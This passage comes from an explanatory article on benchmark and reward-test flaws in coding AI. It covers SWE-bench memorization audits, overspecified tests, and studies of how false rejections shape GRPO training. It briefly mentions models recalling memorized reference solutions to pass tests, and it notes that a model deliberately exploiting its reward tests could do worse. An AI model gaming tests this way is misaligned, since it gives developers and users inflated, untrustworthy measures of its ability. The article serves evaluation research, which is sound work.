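Copying the reference solution works especially well on overspecified tests, because the copy has every incidental choice the tests require, including those an honest solver could not have worked out.

### Memorized fixes

A model may also have seen the reference solution during training, since SWE-bench takes its tasks from popular public projects. In February 2026, OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the task's description, reference solution and tests, and used up to 15 turns to draw out anything the other model had memorized. One judge model rated how much new information each answer contained. Another checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

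All three models could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the description for some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received a task number and part of a sentence about Django making a database query when `username` is `None`. It produced the exact condition in the fix, which also checks the password.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a fix to Astropy had changed, and quoted a comment from the deleted code.
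- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task number and gave the new pattern that Django uses to validate usernames.

These examples prove that the models had been trained on some of the tasks. They don't show how far memorization raised the scores, because OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of tasks each model had memorized.

Recalling the reference solution helps a model most when the tests are overspecified. Suppose two models can both write a correct fix for a task, but the test requires an unstated detail that a solver guesses 30% of the time. A model that has never seen the fix passes 30% of the time. A model that recalls the fix half the time, and guesses otherwise, passes 65% of the time. On a fair test, both would always pass, so the 35-point gap comes entirely from recall.

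OpenAI concludes that models that saw the problems in training are more likely to succeed, because they have the extra information needed to pass underspecified tests. The task described earlier, in which GPT-5.2 recalled Django's `edit_only` parameter, seems to be a real example of this.

That conclusion is plausible, but GPT-5.2 evidently failed to recall or guess many of the details that other tasks required, since the submission that gains the most from Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests also uses it. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models to reproduce the required details from the issue, with and without the project's code, and comparing models released at different times. This would help separate recall from sensible inference.

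In February, OpenAI found much less memorization of SWE-Bench Pro than of the older benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete reference solution. By April, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI noted in its launch announcement for GPT-5.5 that labs had seen evidence of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro too. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. For a benchmark with overspecified tests, the second score could cover only the tasks that nobody flagged. If a model leads on the full benchmark but not on those tasks, its lead may depend on knowing what the tests expect.

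### How a false rejection changes what a model learns

In training, a false rejection does more than lower a number. Many coding models learn through a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which works in three steps:

1. The model writes several programs for the same task.
2. The tests give each program a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. Training makes programs with above-average rewards more likely and programs with below-average rewards less likely.

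Suppose a model writes eight `dedupe` programs, six of them correct, but the test requires the original order and only three pass. The average reward is 0.375.

| Programs | Meet the specification | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that keep the order | yes | 1 | +0.625 |
| Three that sort | yes | 0 | −0.375 |
| Two that return the list unchanged | no | 0 | −0.375 |

Training discourages the sorting programs and the broken ones equally, and encourages only the programs that share the reference's choice. With a fair test, training would have encouraged all six correct programs equally. Over many tasks, this should push the model towards the habits of whoever wrote the reference solutions. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) makes the general point that false acceptances reinforce wrong behaviour and false rejections penalize correct behaviour.

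If a test rejects every program, all eight rewards are 0. No program is above or below average, so the model learns nothing from the task. This wastes computing time but doesn't teach the model a bad habit. An unfair test can mislead the model only when it still accepts some of the programs.

### Reward experiments without code

Chen and colleagues measured the harm from rewarding a model based on an incomplete list of right answers. They used two tasks, neither involving code. In both, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the answer lists, and the researchers trained two copies of a smaller Qwen model that differed only in the list used to reward them. They repeated each comparison six times.

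In the first task, the model had to give a whole number between 1 and 100 that met a stated rule. The researchers could compute every right answer, and the model-written lists contained 92.6% of them. Training with these lists raised accuracy from 88.8% to 95.3%. Training with the complete lists raised it to 97.2%, which is 1.9 points higher.

The second task was to give a word with a particular meaning. The model-written lists contained only about half of the answers in WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms. This time the model trained on those lists scored 72.6%, 18.5 points below the model trained with WordNet as its reward, which scored 91.1%. WordNet itself leaves out some valid synonyms, and it was also the final test for both models. The 18.5-point gap therefore measures agreement with WordNet and probably overstates the loss in real accuracy.

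The loss also can't come from false rejections alone, because about a quarter of the answers that the model-written lists rewarded before training were wrong according to WordNet.

Chen and colleagues had predicted that the model would stop giving correct answers that were missing from its list and would offer a narrower range of answers, but neither happened. Answers missing from the list made up 11.2% of the model's correct answers before training and 12.1% afterwards, and its answers were slightly more varied than those of the model trained on WordNet's lists. The training was short, so the narrowing might appear later. The way the rewards work implies a push towards the reference's style, but this experiment doesn't confirm it.

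### Reward experiments with code

He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 contest problems, once with the tests from TACO, an older dataset, and once with their own HardTests. They then evaluated both models on 105 new problems.

| Model | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

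Training with better tests on the same problems produced a better model, but the evidence is thin. The gap in the first column amounts to between two and three problems, and the gap in the second to eight. The experiment also can't show whether accepting more correct programs or rejecting more incorrect ones mattered, because HardTests does both better than TACO. On programs by another small Qwen model, HardTests accepted 92% of the correct ones, compared with 79% for TACO, and 79% of the programs it accepted were correct, compared with 61% for TACO.

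He and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 of its own solutions. Its first-attempt score fell to 36.0% after training on solutions that had passed HardTests, 34.0% on solutions that had failed, and 32.8% on a random mixture. The mixture is unlikely to be truly worse than the failures, so differences of a point or two on these 105 problems probably mean little.

The most direct evidence about false rejections comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, which audited 2,001 tasks based on real bug fixes from the SWE-Gym training collection and found that 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. The researchers then trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty, three times on each set. The models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified tasks and 2.7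 points higher on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro.

The gain is modest, but it came from replacing fewer than 200 tasks, since 314 tasks appeared in both sets. Only 42 of the audited tasks had repaired descriptions, so the experiment mainly tested the removal of unfair tasks. Because every run had the same number of training steps, the result can't show whether false rejections limit what a model can eventually learn or only slow its learning. Theoretical work cited in the paper suggests that they mainly slow learning.

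Dropping every task that the model never solves is a common shortcut in training, but it did not improve scores when the researchers tried it. In the original set, 74% of the never-solved tasks had unfair tests, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. However, the never-solved tasks with unfair tests had almost never affected training, because every attempt failed and received a reward of 0. The unfair tasks that the model sometimes solved stayed in the set and supplied about a fifth of the groups from which the model learned.

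Adding a missing requirement to the task description raised the untrained model's rewards. The model passed about two more attempts out of eight on the repaired tasks, and in one case a single added sentence took it from zero passes to seven.

Catching more false acceptances made less difference. The same researchers added tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches that had been passing, and found no detectable change in the final scores. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used short Python problems to compare training with about three tests per problem to training with about a hundred. Both models improved, and the amount of reward given to wrong programs stayed flat throughout training under the weaker tests. These results don't show that false acceptances are harmless, because three-quarters of the wrong patches still passed in the first study, and a model that learned to exploit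 its tests deliberately could do much worse.

Developers who make reward tests stricter have to decide how many correct programs they are willing to reject. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* sets a limit in advance. On one problem, new tests cut false acceptances from 20.3% to 3.0%, but the share of supposedly correct programs that passed also fell, from 100% to 80.5%. The researchers kept the new tests because a manual check suggested that the old ones had missed many subtleties. They rejected other new tests that used inputs outside the specification or made most correct programs time out.

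Partial credit can reduce the penalty from false rejections. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) found that about 30% of its generated tests were invalid, and that some survived the filter and kept rejecting correct programs. Rewarding partial success consistently improved the trained models. If the reward were simply the share of tests passed, a correct program that failed one unfair test out of 40 would score 0.975 instead of 0, but so would a program with a real bug that only one test catches.
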